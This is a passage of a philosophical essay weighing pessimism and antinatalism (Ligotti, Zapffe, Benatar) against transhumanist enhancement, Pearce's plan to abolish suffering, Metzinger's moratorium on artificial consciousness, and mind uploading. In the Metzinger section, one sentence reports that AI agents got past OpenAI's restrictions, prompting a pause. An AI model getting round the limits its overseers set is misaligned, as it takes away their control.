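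The reviewer for Biostasis thinks that Ligotti's real target is singularitarianism. Ligotti's arguments concern only whether the result of an intelligence explosion could do anybody any good. Philosophical pessimism has no bearing on whether such an explosion will occur, which is singularitarianism's central forecast.

Ligotti first argues that the world is not heading anywhere, so speeding up technology brings us no closer to a destination. This is a fair reply to Kurzweil, who thinks the universe has one, but a poor reply to somebody who wants a cure for dementia. When a pain stops, the person is better off, whatever later becomes of the universe. Ligotti's own pessimism depends on the same principle, because he thinks suffering is bad even though it has no cosmic significance. If pain can matter without a cosmic purpose, so can relief. A nihilist could deny that either matters. But if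 nothing matters, as the philosopher Guy Kahane points out, then neither does the fact that nothing matters, and the nihilist has no reason to call life a horror.

Ligotti concedes that optimists and pessimists are in a permanent stalemate, because nobody has a formula for weighing hurt against happiness. It would therefore be hard for him to argue that the relief will never outweigh the pain. Because of the stalemate, he places the burden of proof on people who want to create new lives. Even if that is fair, it does not justify confidence that an enhanced life would be bad.

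His next argument is about determinism. A review on LessWrong, *“The Conspiracy against the Human Race,” by Thomas Ligotti*, reports that he seems to find the project of creating a new humanity impossible or paradoxical because determinism is true. The reasoning could go like this:

1. Causes that we did not choose fix all our choices.
2. To remake ourselves freely, we would have to choose what to become independently of such causes.
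3. Therefore we cannot remake ourselves freely.

Many philosophers would reject the second premise, because they think a choice can be free even if it has causes. But even if Ligotti is right, transhumanists can accept his conclusion and carry on, since self-modification does not require this kind of freedom. A chess program that follows fixed rules can improve by playing against itself. A man who knows he will drink any whisky in the house can get rid of it, and he will be sober tomorrow even if earlier causes made him pour it away.

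Some transhumanists seem to want to be the ultimate source of their own nature, and determinism does rule that out. Whoever chose the values of the first posthumans would be guided by values that came from evolution and upbringing. This should temper talk of taking charge of our own evolution, but it doesn't affect how long people live or how much pain they feel.

Ligotti finds determinism itself horrifying, as he does the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that the self is only a model the brain makes. The Biostasis reviewer considers determinism part of a scientific view of the world and sees no reason to despair over it. Ligotti himself remarks that neuroscientists feel only "the thrill of discovery" as they trace more and more of our behaviour to wiring and heredity.

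Ligotti's argument from determinism also undermines his own remedy. According to the LessWrong review, he hopes that "the last of us" might also be "the best of us" and decide to stop reproducing. But if determined beings cannot freely improve themselves, they cannot freely decide to die out either. Ligotti also suggests that pessimism may be weakly hereditary and that nature has "all but deselected" it. If he is right, the people he persuades will leave no children and everyone else will carry on reproducing. Voluntary extinction needs the agreement of almost every fertile person on Earth, whereas a few laboratories could develop a treatment for misery. The LessWrong reviewer argues more cautiously that engineering suffering away may be difficult, but no more so than getting everybody to join the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.

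Ligotti's last charge is that transhumanists have never confronted the possibility that extinction is better than enhancement. Baker read his audience a passage in which Ligotti calls humanity's removal from the planet a "magnificent move" and says no evil would come of it. Baker thought the passage was about as opposed to transhumanism as a paragraph could be.

The charge is wrong about what transhumanists have discussed. The LessWrong review mentions two lines of work that Ligotti overlooks. Abolitionism, which David Pearce defends, is the programme of ending suffering through technology, and Fun Theory asks whether and how people could go on enjoying themselves for an arbitrarily long time. Vinge raised the problem of boredom as early as 1993. Some critics even think transhumanists are too comfortable with the end of humanity. According to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*,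 Adam Kirsch finds that they agree with radical environmentalists that humanity should end.

Fun Theory is only a partial answer, though, because a proof that a thousand-year life need never become dull would not show that anyone should start one. Ligotti can still compare ending human suffering through enhancement with ending it by having no more children. He thinks that having no more children deprives nobody, since those who never exist cannot miss anything. Enhancement may fail, and several more generations will suffer while researchers work on it. The LessWrong reviewer quotes Zapffe's statement that no "future triumph or metamorphosis" can justify blighting a human being against his will.

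This objection is serious for anyone who already thinks most present lives are bad. Others will want a reason to think so, since many people say they are glad to be alive. The Biostasis reviewer complains that antinatalists usually treat such people as deluded. Zapffe's four mechanisms make that reply easy, because he can count cheerfulness as evidence of repression and misery as evidence of insight. This is a weakness in a theory about how people feel, since no testimony could then count against it.

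### If human nature is the problem, why not change it?

In 2021 the philosopher Ole Martin Moen used Zapffe's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that pessimists should support enhancement more eagerly than optimists do, and that the prospect of enhancement gives them a reason to reject antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Moen uses "enhancement" to mean using biotechnology to raise people's abilities or well-being above a normal healthy level, rather than to treat illness.

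Moen first sets out the premises that take Zapffe from pessimism to antinatalism:

1. Human lives contain so much suffering and so little happiness that they tend not to be worth living.
2. Only extinction can end this suffering, because it comes from human nature and not from the way people organise society.
3. It is wrong to create a life that one cannot reasonably expect to be worth living.

Moen compares the situation to a game in which the pieces themselves are at fault, so that changing the rules will not help. Biotechnology might change the pieces. If it made people happy enough, the second premise would be false, the first would no longer describe the people it had changed, and Zapffe would have no remaining objection to having children. (David Benatar would, because his antinatalism condemns creating any life that contains some harm, however good the rest of it is.)

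On this reasoning, the worse life is now, the more people stand to gain from changing their nature. Moen adds that the usual objections to enhancement lose their force if Zapffe is right. Some critics say that medicine should only restore the sick to health, but Zapffe regards the normal human condition, full of anxiety and dread, as a kind of sickness. Others call enhancement a misguided pursuit of perfection, but Zapffe's followers would be pursuing only a life worth living. Still others fear that enhancement might lead to human extinction. Verdoux accepted that danger for the sake of enhancement, but a pessimist of Zapffe's kind would not even count extinction as a loss, because he already prefers it to the present. Moen concludes that such a pessimist has nothing to lose by trying enhancement.

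That conclusion leaves out the possibility that enhancement makes life much worse. Jim Crawford, an antinatalist whose book the Biostasis reviewer discusses, warns that technologies that can produce great joy can also produce great suffering. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters, with extinction valued at 0 and life as it is now at −1.

| Result of trying | Value | Chance | Value × chance |
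|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement succeeds | +10 | 50% | +5.00 |
| Humanity dies out | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Nothing changes | −1 | 29% | −0.29 |
| Technology creates a hell | −1,000 | 1% | −10.00 |

The total is −5.29, well below the −1 of leaving things alone. If the hell is impossible and its 1 per cent goes to "nothing changes", the total rises to +4.70 and Moen is right. Pessimists who accept his argument therefore need a reason to think that the worst outcome is extremely unlikely, or much less bad than −1,000. Pessimists especially should hesitate to assume this, since they already believe that evolution produced something terrible by accident.

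Even without the possibility of hell, trying has to be better than both the present and deliberate extinction. Suppose that success has only a 2 per cent chance, extinction still has a 20 per cent chance, and nothing changes in the other 78 per cent of cases. The expected value is then −0.58, which is better than going on as we are but worse than deliberate extinction.

Moen's argument also supports only part of the transhumanist programme. Because Zapffe blames our misery on intelligence, he gives us a reason not to make people cleverer unless something else makes them happier. A longer life is also no benefit while life is not worth living. Of the three aims that transhumanists commonly name, only greater well-being is a good idea from the start, and greater intelligence and longer life should come after it. If Zapffe's diagnosis is correct, singularitarians who expect greater intelligence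 to come first and make us happy later have the order wrong.

Zapffe seems to have discussed biotechnology only twice, so it is unclear whether he would have agreed with Moen. In *On the Tragic* (1941), his main work, he mentioned the idea in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* that controlling genes might abolish people's need for metaphysical answers, but he dismissed it as a curiosity because the science was so thin. In the dialogue with Tønnessen, he treated life extension as one more distraction. Moen points out that the first remark concerns feasibility and the second overlooks the possibility that technology could change human nature.

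*The Last Messiah* contains a harder reply. Zapffe thought that communism and psychoanalysis were both trying to make people fit for life by trapping their surplus thoughts. Such "deliberate degeneration" might save the species for a while, he wrote, but would bring it no peace. He compared it to a giant deer breaking off the ends of its antlers, which would have let it live longer but betrayed what it was. He also thought that depression is often a sign of deeper insight rather than an illness. On that view, a drug that cured it would take away that insight.

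Moen expects this objection and answers that if suffering is the problem, a treatment that removes suffering solves the problem rather than hiding it. He reads Zapffe as concerned mainly with suffering, and much in the essay supports this reading, but he allows that Zapffe may also have thought meaninglessness bad in itself. If so, a population of contented people who could no longer ask what life is for would not be a solution. Zapffe never says clearly whether suffering or meaninglessness troubles him more. He also doesn't consider people who see everything the hunter saw and can bear it. Evolution has produced few such people, but that hardly shows that nobody could produce more of them.

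Moen has another argument for readers moved by the hunter's feeling for the animals. If humans died out, wild animals would go on starving and eating one another, perhaps in greater numbers. A pessimist who cares about all suffering should therefore want intelligent beings to stay and do something about it. Ligotti avoids this difficulty only by hinting that the last people might destroy all other life as well. The Biostasis reviewer goes further than Moen and suggests that antinatalists who want to reduce suffering have a reason to live as long as possible, which would make them life-extensionists.

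None of this helps a couple deciding this year whether to have a child, since the technology that would make the child's life worth living does not exist. A strict follower of Zapffe could answer that people should work on enhancement and have no children until it is ready. If everyone did this and the work took longer than a lifetime, humanity would die out before finishing it.

### Life extension without hope

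An essay in The Philosophical Salon describes a transhumanism that starts from a bleak view of the world and does not try to escape it. It draws on Albert Camus, who used the word "absurd" for the clash between our demand for meaning and a world that offers none. Camus thought we should keep this clash in view, and that hoping for another life was one way of avoiding it. The essay therefore rejects Kurzweil's promises, but it criticizes Francis Fukuyama and other opponents of enhancement just as strongly. It uses Friedrich Nietzsche's criticism to argue that they make a virtue of human weakness and resent anyone who wants to be stronger.

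An absurdist transhumanist expects to die but wants to delay death to have more time to live with full awareness. Such a person welcomes artificial organs and limbs, as well as treatments that slow mental decline. The essay rejects mind uploading because a copy would supposedly be stuck with the dead person's old desires and could never revise its values. It also rejects cryonics, on the grounds that people who have themselves frozen are avoiding life in the hope of a better age.

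The absurdist can answer Ligotti's complaint about the missing destination, because the absurdist never claimed to have one. It is less clear that the absurdist can also answer Zapffe, who would probably call this attitude a sublimation. He noted that people can make suffering bearable by focusing on its heroic side, as the absurdist does by calling a hip replacement a revolt against death.

The list of permitted technologies is also hard to defend. If replacing a worn-out heart at 80 counts as revolt, replacing it again at 180 should count too, and no particular repair turns postponement into an attempt at immortality. The difference lies in what the patient expects, so even someone who signs up for cryonics could be as free of illusions as Camus wanted, provided they think it will almost certainly fail. Philosophical pessimists will have the more basic objection that extra time to contemplate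 the absurd is a benefit only if a life spent that way is worth its suffering, which the absurdist takes for granted.

### Cosmic pessimism among the Mormon transhumanists

Baker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of religion, gave his talk at a 2016 conference of Mormon transhumanists. He said he was not against transhumanism and wanted to strengthen it with the hardest challenge he could find. He chose "cosmic pessimism", which he took from Ligotti and the philosophers Eugene Thacker and Ray Brassier.

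Thacker distinguishes the world (reality as people experience and use it) from the earth (reality in itself) and the planet (reality without us). The planet is so indifferent to people that it is dangerous to them. Baker suspected that transhumanists are confident because they consider only the world. He also doubted the principle of sufficient reason, the claim that everything has a cause or explanation. If some things have no explanation, or none that a mind could grasp, more intelligence will not necessarily make reality more intelligible.

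Like Ord's limits, this counts against the idea of an all-knowing superintelligence, but it is a weak objection to more modest hopes. People have often controlled things without fully understanding them. Farmers, for example, bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The universe's indifference is also one of the better arguments for technology, since we cannot rely on it to keep us safe. Baker acknowledged that transhumanists' definition of their movement includes studying the dangers of technology, so they are not all as naive as Ligotti supposes.

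Baker's most original point is about becoming a god, which Mormons hope to do and Mormon transhumanists expect technology to help with. In much Mormon thought, God suffers along with his creation. If God's work is "sitting in the blood and the mud with humanity" and trying to save people, those who become gods will have to do the same forever. Baker called this "somewhat horrific" and suggested that immortality might be inevitable without being good.

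His worry does not depend on Mormon doctrine. Zapffe's hunter came to harm because he had begun to feel what other creatures feel. Posthumans with wider knowledge and deeper sympathy would have far more to grieve over. They could avoid that grief by caring less, but few transhumanists would consider this an improvement. The alternative is to reduce the suffering they would know about, before or while trying to create such minds.

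## Could technology end suffering, and would that satisfy the pessimist?

Moen's case for enhancement works against Zapffe because Zapffe objects to human lives as they now are. The South African philosopher David Benatar is much harder to satisfy. He holds that coming into existence harms everyone whose life contains anything bad, so he would still object even if technology made nearly everybody happy.

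### Benatar's two arguments

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, bases his first argument on four claims:

1. It is bad when there is pain.
2. It is good when there is pleasure.
3. A lack of pain is good, whether or not anybody exists to enjoy it.
4. A lack of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it.

Here "pain" and "pleasure" mean harms and benefits of every kind. Benatar means the third claim as a comparison, so it does not require a person who never exists to be glad of anything. The absence of pain is better than the pain the person would have had, while the absence of pleasure is no worse than the pleasure they would have had. Never existing therefore has one advantage over existing, and existing has none over never existing. On this view, even a blissful life with a single pinprick is worse than never existing.

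Benatar supports this asymmetry with four judgements that he thinks most people share. We have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It is strange to have a child for that child's benefit, but not strange to refrain because the child would suffer. Parents can regret having a suffering child for that child's sake, but nobody can regret not having a happy child for the sake of the child who never existed. We feel sad for distant people who suffer, but not for the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands.

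People can share these judgements for other reasons. The blog Nintil explains the first by the heavy burden of pregnancy and raising a child, and accepts that if we could create people with good lives by pressing a button, it would be wrong not to. Benatar thinks this implication counts against the explanation. Anyone comfortable with that implication has little reason to accept his fourth claim.

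The asymmetry is also insufficient for antinatalism, as Benatar says himself, because it does not show how great the harm of existing is. His second argument, about the quality of life, is meant to supply that. First, he argues that people judge their own lives badly. They remember the good more than the bad, get used to misfortune, and compare themselves with others, so they overlook troubles that everyone has. In Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism* he adds that most people rate their quality of life as above average, which he calls impossible. (Most people can be above the mean if a few are very badly off, but they cannot be above the median.)

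Next, he lists what people leave out, such as lasting pain. According to a 2012 article, more than 116 million Americans had pain that lasted weeks to years. Finally, he argues that even someone who rejects all this should worry about the risk that a child will suffer something terrible. In his view, parents play "Russian Roulette" with a life that is not theirs.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger tried to avoid the bias in people's memories by asking about single moments. *Let's Read* (2021), a blog commentary on Benatar's later book *The Human Predicament* (2017), quotes his results. Volunteers received text messages at random times and reported whether the moment just before was worth reliving. On average they said yes 31 per cent of the time, and the number of good moments in a week ranged from 0 to 36. The volunteers were surprised and began to explain the scores away. One objected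 that most of his moments were neutral. He may have been right, since someone might not want to relive an hour of paperwork even if they hadn't suffered during it. The experiment suggests that good moments are rarer than people suppose, but it doesn't show that bad ones outnumber them.

Benatar's longer argument has a similar gap. Klampfer (2024) reports in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths* that several critics grant that Benatar may have shown our lives to be much worse than we think, but deny that he has shown them to be bad on the whole.

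### Pearce's gradients

David Pearce agrees with much of this and still wants humanity to continue. In an online question-and-answer thread by Pfhorrest, Olivier5 and Pearce, he calls himself a "soft" antinatalist, accepts a version of the asymmetry and says he would not choose to have children. But he thinks the biology of suffering can be changed.

Pearce calls the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant experience *hedonic zero*. He wants to raise the whole range of human feeling above zero while keeping its ups and downs, which he calls "gradients" of well-being. Pain is useful as a signal that something is wrong, but he thinks a drop from great pleasure to slight pleasure could serve the same purpose. He always wants to beat his chess program and always loses, but the frustrated desire does not make him suffer unless he is already in a dark mood.

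He also answers the treadmill critique. Ordinary technology doesn't change the mechanism that returns people to their usual mood, so he doubts that people today are happier than stone-age hunter-gatherers. Changing the relevant genes would raise the level they return to.

Parents could use embryo screening or gene editing to choose favourable versions of the genes SCN9A, which affects pain sensitivity, and FAAH and FAAH-OUT, which affect pain and mood. People already alive could take drugs that boost the body's own opioids. For other animals, Pearce proposes replacing slaughterhouses with cultured meat and using gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance. He thinks a low-pain living world is technically possible within decades, but he expects the politics to take much longer and speaks of a hundred-year plan.

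The best evidence for his view is that a few people already live somewhat like this. In 2019 researchers described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman in her seventies with unusual variants of FAAH and FAAH-OUT, who had felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life. She had burned herself many times without noticing until she smelled her own flesh. Her case shows that a person can be cheerful and function well for seventy years, but it also suggests that milder signals may not protect people in every way pain does. Engineers would have to build a replacement warning system before they removed pain.

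Pearce replies to stricter antinatalists that people who refuse to have children leave the future to those who have them. If any inherited trait inclines people to antinatalism, each generation will have less of it. He calls this argument fatal to their position and cites evidence that religious people have more children than secular ones.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that antinatalists will ever empty the world, but it does not show that having a child is permissible. Cheating is wrong even though honest traders may lose business to cheats. An idea can also survive even if its believers have no children. Celibate monks, for example, have recruited other people's children for well over a thousand years. The argument also threatens Pearce's programme. He expects parents who choose genes for happiness to make natural selection favour it, but if the most religious families have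 the most children and are the least willing to edit embryos, the old genes will keep spreading. He promises that nobody will be forced to be happy, but he also predicts that people may eventually regard conceiving a child in the old way as child abuse.

### A worst hour that is mildly pleasant

Suppose the programme succeeds and produces a posthuman called Vera. Every hour of her life rates between +5 and +90, where 0 is neutral, and she never feels even a pinprick. We can leave her death aside for now.

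Because Vera's life contains no pain, never existing would have no advantage for her. *Reply to Benatar* (Brown, 2013) quotes Benatar's statement that a life containing only good "is neither a harm nor a benefit". We should be indifferent between such a life and no life. Benatar's asymmetry therefore gives nobody a reason either to prevent Vera's existence or to create her. Pearce's technology could remove the objection to creating posthumans, but it would still not be a loss if they never existed.

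Brown thinks this indifference leads to a contradiction. Suppose Vera could have had a duller life, with hours between +5 and +10. If each of the two lives is exactly as good as never existing, they must be as good as each other, yet the duller one is obviously worse. Benatar could avoid the contradiction by saying that Vera's existence is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to her non-existence, but he would have to give up his claim that the two are equally good. People often feel this way about two very different careers, and a small raise in one does not settle the choice.

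Benatar has more trouble with whether a lesser pleasure is a bad. In an earlier version of Brown's example, a woman named Jemima exists but feels neither pleasure nor pain. Benatar answered that never existing would be better for her. Since she has no pain, the missing pleasure is presumably what harms her, because she exists to be deprived of it. But Vera at +5 is also missing pleasure, since this hour is 85 points below her best. If lacking all pleasure harms Jemima, Benatar needs a reason why lacking most of it does not harm Vera. The table shows how much the answer matters.

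| Life | If only pain is bad | If missing pleasure is bad too |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss with one pinprick | Slight harm | Harm |
| No pleasure and no pain | No harm | Harm |
| Vera, from +5 to +90 | No harm | Harm |
| Always the greatest possible pleasure | No harm | No harm |

Benatar's remark about lives containing only good fits the middle column, and his answer about Jemima fits the last. The middle column is more plausible. A mildly pleasant hour is worse than a wonderful one, but it is hard to see how it could be worse for Vera than no hour at all. If pleasure has no upper limit, the view in the last column also condemns every possible life, and technology could not change that.

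Pearce unintentionally raises a further difficulty. He suggests that minds living between +80 and +100 might think of anything below +80 the way we think of the dark night of the soul, even though it would be richer than any human peak. Someone who thinks pain is whatever drives a creature away from damage could conclude that Vera suffers at +5 after all. Pearce can reject this because he thinks suffering depends on how a state feels, not on its function.

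Benatar's second argument applies less well to Vera. He grants that nobody can be mistaken about whether they are feeling pleasure now. Vera could still be wrong about how well her life is going as a whole, especially if engineers gave her a cheerful temperament. Benatar judges lives against an ideal, and he counts limited intelligence, poor understanding and a short life among our misfortunes. Transhumanists have very similar complaints. Vera may do far better than we do on all of these and still fall short of his ideal, since Benatar suggests that perhaps "only perfect lives are worth starting", meaning lives that involve no harm at all.

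Klampfer objects to such a standard. When Eliud Kipchoge ran a marathon in under two hours, no sensible reporter complained that a pronghorn antelope could do it in 45 minutes. Any mind will also be ignorant of more things than it knows, so if every gap in its knowledge counts as a bad, its score for knowledge will always be negative. Benatar can reply that low expectations hide our misfortunes from us. But his argument was meant to show that existing is a great harm, and Vera's remaining shortfalls look small. He also accepts that some acts harm people without being wrong, so he would need a new argument to show that her parents were wrong to have her, unless the technology was so unreliable that the roulette argument applied again.

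### Benatar on enhancement and longer life

Benatar sometimes sounds like a supporter of Pearce. When a critic defended pain as useful, Benatar answered that it would be "so much better" to have its benefits without the pain. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he wrote that we may try to make our lives less bad, as long as we don't spread the suffering by creating more people. Neither remark counts against enhancing people who already exist.

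Singh (2018), in *Life, Procreation, and Transcendence*, applies the same thought to people who do not exist yet. He once defended antinatalism and still thinks Benatar's arguments are strong. But he argues that Benatar has overlooked or barely explored the conditions under which people could have children with little or no harm, and that enhancement might create those conditions.

Benatar values longer life more than one might expect of a pessimist. He thinks death is bad even when it ends a bad life, because it annihilates the person. Klampfer reads him as holding that immortality would be bad too. That seems too simple, since a passage Klampfer quotes suggests eternal beings would have less need to leave a mark on the universe. *The Human Predicament* treats present promises of endless life as fantasy, but Benatar also suspects that people who say they would not want it say so because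 they cannot have it.

Benatar's view that death is bad for the person who dies changes the verdict on Vera. If she will die, her life contains something bad, and by the asymmetry her life is a harm, however pleasant every hour of it was. Pearce's programme would therefore not satisfy Benatar unless Vera also lived forever, and even Kurzweil does not promise that to minds made of software.

### Why Pearce expects a biological explosion

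Pearce does not rely on a machine superintelligence to do any of this, and he doubts that digital computers can be conscious. He set out his alternative in a 2012 essay, "The Biointelligence Explosion".

His main reason is the *binding problem*. When someone watches a red ball roll past, separate groups of neurons register its colour, shape and movement, but the person sees a single moving ball. Pearce thinks a digital computer only carries out separate steps, so even if each step involved a brief experience, nothing would join those experiences into one subject. He believes that brains achieve binding through quantum effects, in which many neurons briefly share a single physical state. Few neuroscientists agree. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would last less than a trillionth of a second in the brain. Even if Pearce's explanation of binding is wrong, digital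 minds might still be impossible for some other reason.

In the forum thread his example of such a machine is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He calls it an "ignorant zombie", meaning that it acts intelligently but experiences nothing. He also thinks people define superintelligence too narrowly. Human intelligence evolved partly through reading other minds and cooperating with them, so a machine that turned the world into paperclips would lack much of what he means by superintelligence.

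But Good's loop requires only that machines design machines well. AlphaGo did not need to enjoy Go to win. Pearce himself imagines zombie AIs guarding the universe against the return of suffering, which would take enormous ability. His argument gives some reason to doubt that machines will understand what matters to us, but hardly any reason to think they cannot surpass our abilities.

In the *biointelligence explosion*, people edit their own genes to become cleverer and kinder, then use their improved minds to design better edits, using ordinary AI as a tool. Gene editing would remove Chalmers's objection to reproduction as a route to greater intelligence, but the loop would be very slow. If each generation lasted 25 years and improved on the last by 10 per cent, a thousandfold improvement would take 73 generations, or about 1,800 years. Editing the brains of living adults could speed this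 up. So could leaving more of the design to AI, but then AI would be driving the explosion.

### Who suffers on the way?

Pearce admits he finds it dispiriting that billions will suffer and die before his plan is complete. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, about 13 billion people will be born during a hundred-year plan, and none of them will have agreed to it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has explained why this might matter morally, in an argument summarised in *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity’s Cosmic Significance* (Lo Sapio, 2024). We may break someone's arm to pull them from a car that is about to explode, but not to improve their memory. Without consent, we may harm people to save them from something worse but not to give them a benefit. A child who does not yet exist is in no danger, so its parents cannot claim to be rescuing it.

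Nintil replies with a thought experiment about a magic fist that makes everyone it punches more intelligent. If nearly everyone punched so far were glad of it, the blog argues, we would have a duty to keep punching. This is persuasive when we know that earlier recipients were glad, but the first children with edited moods would have no earlier recipients to go by, and some of the edits would go wrong.

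Shiffrin's principle gives no reason against creating Vera, who suffers no harm to consent to, but it is a strong objection to the experiments that lead to her. Pearce answers that ordinary reproduction is already a "genetic crapshoot" to which no child consented. That is a good reply to parents who object only to the laboratory, but Benatar would reject both kinds of birth. Pearce's better defence against him is that nobody needs to have a child for the sake of the programme. Most of the 13 billion will be born whether or not anyone edits a gene, and research could spare some of them pain.

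Antinatalism would also involve a transition. Lo Sapio points out that if everyone stopped having children, the last generation would suffer for the sake of people who never exist. As Biostasis notes, Benatar has considered whether creating a few more people could be justified to ease that ending. Singh compares Benatar's route, a phased extinction, with Pearce's, a phased evolution. Benatar's would probably involve fewer victims. Pearce's might lead to an enormous number of good lives, but these would compensate for the victims only if their absence would have been a loss, and under the fourth claim, it would not have been.

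### Metzinger's moratorium

If Pearce is wrong about digital minds, the victims might also include machines. In "Artificial Suffering" (2021), Metzinger argued for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He holds that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, experiences some of its states as bad, and cannot recognise the model as a model, so that it takes the bad states to be its own.

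Nobody knows how to test a machine for these conditions, because no theory of consciousness has general support. Software is easy to copy. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of a system that has one chance in a thousand of being able to suffer. The expected number of sufferers is 10,000, even though the most likely number is none. Metzinger fears an explosion of suffering that begins before anyone recognises it, among beings with no legal standing and no way to complain. He concludes that we should wait until we understand more.

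Torres objected when Bostrom multiplied small chances by vast numbers of future lives. Similar caution applies here, because a large enough number of copies would justify almost any ban. But Metzinger's machines could exist within years, and he asks people only to refrain from making them. Benatar's fourth claim, if true, strengthens Metzinger's case considerably, because the millions of happy digital minds a ban might prevent would never exist to miss anything. Someone who agrees with Nintil about the button would have to count their absence as a serious loss.

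The ban's wording is hard to apply because AI companies do not generally set out to build conscious systems, and without a test nobody can say which of their projects "knowingly" risks creating one. Depending on how strictly it is read, the ban could stop very little or most advanced AI, including research that might relieve suffering. It might also prevent the experiments needed to find out which machines can suffer. It covers all artificial consciousness, although by Metzinger's own third condition a digital Vera, whose states were never bad, could not suffer. He can answer that nobody yet knows how to build such a being reliably.

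In early 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed a milder policy in "Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research", and more than a hundred people signed an open letter supporting it. They would allow research on AI consciousness if it aims to understand consciousness and prevent mistreatment, and if it proceeds in stages with safeguards. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models that April, and in August it let some of them end abusive conversations. The same month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that companies should avoid building systems that even seem conscious, mainly because he worried about the people who would believe they were.

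No government had adopted Metzinger's moratorium by the end of 2025. OpenAI paused in September 2026 because agents had got past its restrictions, not because it worried that they might suffer.

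## Would an uploaded life in a virtual world be yours, and worth having?

Metzinger's ban on artificial consciousness would also rule out mind uploading, unless uploaded minds turned out not to be conscious, in which case hardly anyone would want to be uploaded. Transhumanists who favor a silicon-based future hope that uploaded minds will be conscious. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* quotes Kurzweil's forecast of a "gradual transfer of our intelligence, personality, and skills" to machines. Tiny robots in the nervous system would also create a virtual reality from within, where people would spend more and more of their lives. A mind that ran entirely on a computer could choose a virtual body, change its sex or age, and replace it when it became dull.

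*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next. Nondestructive uploading needs a scanner that can record every neuron and synapse without harming the brain, and none is expected soon. Chalmers adds a fourth possibility for people who leave no brain behind, in which a superintelligence reconstructs them from videos, writings, medical data and the memories of others.

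John Gray told Big Think that uploading would not save the person who once lived. As he understands Kurzweil's plan, only the conscious parts of a mind would go into the computer. But Gray thinks most of what makes us who we are, including the source of our creativity, is unconscious. He said that what survived would be a "thinned-out cartoon". He would not accept that kind of immortality, though he might accept some extra years of healthy life.

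Gray's objection is weak against scanning a brain, because a scan would record the neurons behind unconscious processes along with the rest, and a simulation that left them out would probably not work at all. The objection is much stronger against reconstructing a person from records, because people can't write down what they are unaware of.

Gray (2017), in *Dear Google, please solve death*, asks whether the upload would have a mind or be only "a spectral app", and whether having a body is essential to being human. Questions about the upload's identity, consciousness and quality of life need separate arguments, because someone could agree with Gray that the upload isn't the original person and still think it is conscious, or think that it is the original person and has a terrible life.

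### Is anyone there?

Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living systems can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, or how neurons do, but he sees no difference in principle that would favour neurons.

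His main argument uses gradual uploading. Suppose a woman's neurons are replaced one at a time by chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Throughout, she behaves as before and says she is conscious. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade slowly or stay.

If her consciousness vanishes when one component is replaced, we can imagine replacing that component in ten smaller pieces, and then dividing those pieces further. Eventually, either the change is gradual, or a single neuron or part of a neuron makes the difference between a full mental life and none, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely. If her consciousness fades gradually, at some stage she must see only in black and white while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. She would be thinking normally but be completely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes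 that she stays conscious even after the last neuron has been replaced.

People can be very wrong about their own experience. Some patients who have gone blind through damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. Functionalists can answer that these patients' brains are malfunctioning, whereas the woman's works perfectly. But a biological theorist may deny that a perfectly working chip guarantees accurate knowledge of one's experience. Pearce, who thinks digital computers cannot join separate experiences into one subject, would expect the woman's experience to fade. Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything important that a neuron does, and says the argument fails if it can't.

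In the best-known denial, Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to think than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make someone wet. Chalmers agrees about the rain, but a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts are organised. The comparison with rain therefore can't show that a simulated brain wouldn't think unless we know whether consciousness also depends only on organisation. Chalmers thinks it does, because of the neuron-by-neuron argument.

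He expects most people to stop doubting once they see friends behaving normally after having part of their brains replaced. He is probably right, but their confidence would be poor evidence, because engineers would have built the chips to preserve behaviour, and a friend who felt nothing would behave the same way. Closer To Truth's *Virtual Immortality* criticizes enthusiasts planning a virtual afterlife for ignoring theories of consciousness, and conjectures that no upload could work unless non-biological systems can have inner awareness.

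If biological theorists are right that uploads would not be conscious, a whole civilisation could upload itself without discovering the mistake. Each upload would recommend the procedure to its relatives, until no conscious people remained. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a technologically advanced society with no conscious members "a Disneyland without children". A philosophical pessimist might consider this the kindest possible extinction, since the suffering would stop and nobody would grieve.

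Another argument for emptiness starts from two theories of thought rather than from anything about silicon. The philosopher John McDowell holds that thoughts can be about a world only if the thinker can successfully perceive things and act on them. Robert Brandom holds that having beliefs depends on taking part in a practice in which people ask one another for reasons and correct mistakes.

Someone might live in a private paradise that changes to suit their every wish, with simulated companions who go along with everything. This person would have no independent surroundings to cope with, and nobody would correct them. On either theory, their thoughts might eventually stop being about anything. If having a mind consists in having thoughts about things, there would then be nobody left to enjoy the paradise.

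Many readers will find this so hard to believe that they reject the theories instead. The argument also assumes that pleasure and pain are always about something, which isn't obvious. McDowell himself allowed that a brain that once had a body might keep some sort of mind through its memories. Even if the argument works, it applies only to people who never leave a world that gives them everything they want, not to people in a shared world, where others can refuse them.

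### Is it the same person?

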